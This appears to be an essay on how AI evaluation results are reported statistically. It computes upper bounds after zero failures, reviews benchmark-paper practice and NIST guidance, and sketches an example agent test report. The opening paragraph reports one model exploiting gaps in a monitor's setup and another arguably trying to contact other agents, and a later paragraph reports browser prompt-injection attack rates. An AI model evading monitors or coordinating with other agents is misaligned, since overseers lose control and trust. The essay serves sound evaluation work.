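Elsewhere in its text, OpenAI reports zeros without giving the number of trials. Astra never tried to get around a monitor that had denied it permission, and never attacked the bait in the hacking problems. Percentages reported for other results imply a minimum number of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited gaps in the monitor's setup in 0.3% of cases, and a nonzero rate that rounds to 0.3% requires at least 286 runs. If Astra had at least as many runs, and they were independent, the upper bound on its rate of trying to get around the monitor is at most 1.0%. In the hacking test, Astra "arguably attempted" to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases, which implies at least 400 runs. If the zero for attacks on the bait comes from the same runs, its upper bound is 0.75% or less. These bounds apply to behaviour in the test set, and many of the runs may repeat the same few problems.

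OpenAI added a warning on September 9 that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The warning is correct but would be more useful with the number of runs next to it.

Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on, in 110 browser scenarios with 10 attempts each. That gives an upper bound of 0.27% per attempt on those scenarios if the attempts were independent. The bound for new scenarios would be 2.7% if the 110 were a random sample, but Anthropic curated them, using attacks developed against an older model. The exact number of attempts is also slightly unclear. The same table lists Fable 5's rate without safeguards as 6.04%, which doesn't match a whole number of successes in 1,100 attempts, since 66 would be 6.00% and 67 would be 6.09%. Some attempts were probably invalid, but the table doesn't show how many.

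### Benchmark papers and official guidance

Arawjo writes that only 16% of more than 400 academic benchmark papers report any statistics. The figure appears to come from *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), which covers 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. They were selected from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and 29 experts assessed them using a fixed set of questions. In 71 of the papers (16.0%), the researchers "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results".

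That is a narrower finding than Arawjo's wording suggests, since a paper could print a standard deviation without using it in a comparison. The coding was fairly noisy. Second reviewers checked 46 of the papers, and agreement averaged a kappa of 0.52 across all the questions. The true share could differ from 16% by several points, but it could be a majority only if the coding contained a great many errors. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so the survey doesn't show what researchers do now.

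Bean and colleagues also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their tasks. For the rest, it is unclear which population of tasks an interval for new tasks would describe, even if the interval is calculated correctly.

NIST has begun to write guidance on such tests. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued a first draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31. Arawjo describes proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute as asking evaluators to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals and to mitigate the errors of model judges. In Arawjo's view, such calls often stop short of recommending methods. An evaluator could therefore comply by printing the normal error bar, including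 its zero width after a run with no failures. (The mixed models in NIST's separate AI 800-3 are one more specific option.)

The draft is mainly about measuring what models can do. Its introduction, quoted in a comment from Princeton University, says that many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness. The comment urges NIST to make reliability a separate objective. No revised version of the draft seems to have appeared since. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, still referred evaluators of agents to AI 800-2 and excluded the interpretation of results from its own scope.

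### A complete report for 2 failures in 50

Everything a reader needs to know about the flight agent fits in less than a page. The details below are invented, but a tester could supply each of them with little effort.

> The flight agent failed 2 of 50 trials. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for its failure rate is 0.5% to 13.7%. The rate is for single attempts by version 3.1 of the agent, with its default settings, to book a domestic flight for one passenger on three named airlines' websites. The tester drew 50 bookings at random from the 12,400 that customers requested in October 2026 and ran the agent once on each. She chose the number of trials and the type of interval before the first run, ran no other tests of this version, and discarded no runs. Crashes and timeouts would have counted as failures, but none occurred. A script marked each trial by comparing the reservation in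 the database with the customer's request. A second person checked all 50 reservations without seeing the script's results and agreed with every one. The script also caught all 30 bookings in which the tester had deliberately introduced errors.

The rule about crashes matters because a tester who drops failed runs as technical faults can turn 2 failures in 50 trials into 0 in 48, which gives an interval of 0% to 7.4%.

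The tester included the spoiled bookings because the 50 trials contain only 2 failures, too few to show how well the script detects them. The script caught all 30 spoiled bookings, which puts its detection rate above 90.5% with 95% confidence, provided that the errors she introduced resemble the agent's own mistakes. If she had used a language model as the judge, she would also need to report its false-alarm rate and the number of hand-marked passes used to estimate it.

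If she had run 10 bookings five times each, the report should have given the number of bookings with at least one failure as well as the total. If the buyer had set a limit in advance, the report would have given the one-sided bound of 12.1% instead of the interval.

She could also publish a file with one row per trial, giving the booking, the verdict and any error message. Similar files would have filled most of the gaps in the two system cards, including how the 59 failures were distributed across the 61 coding prompts and how many tasks were flagged for both of OpenAI's models.
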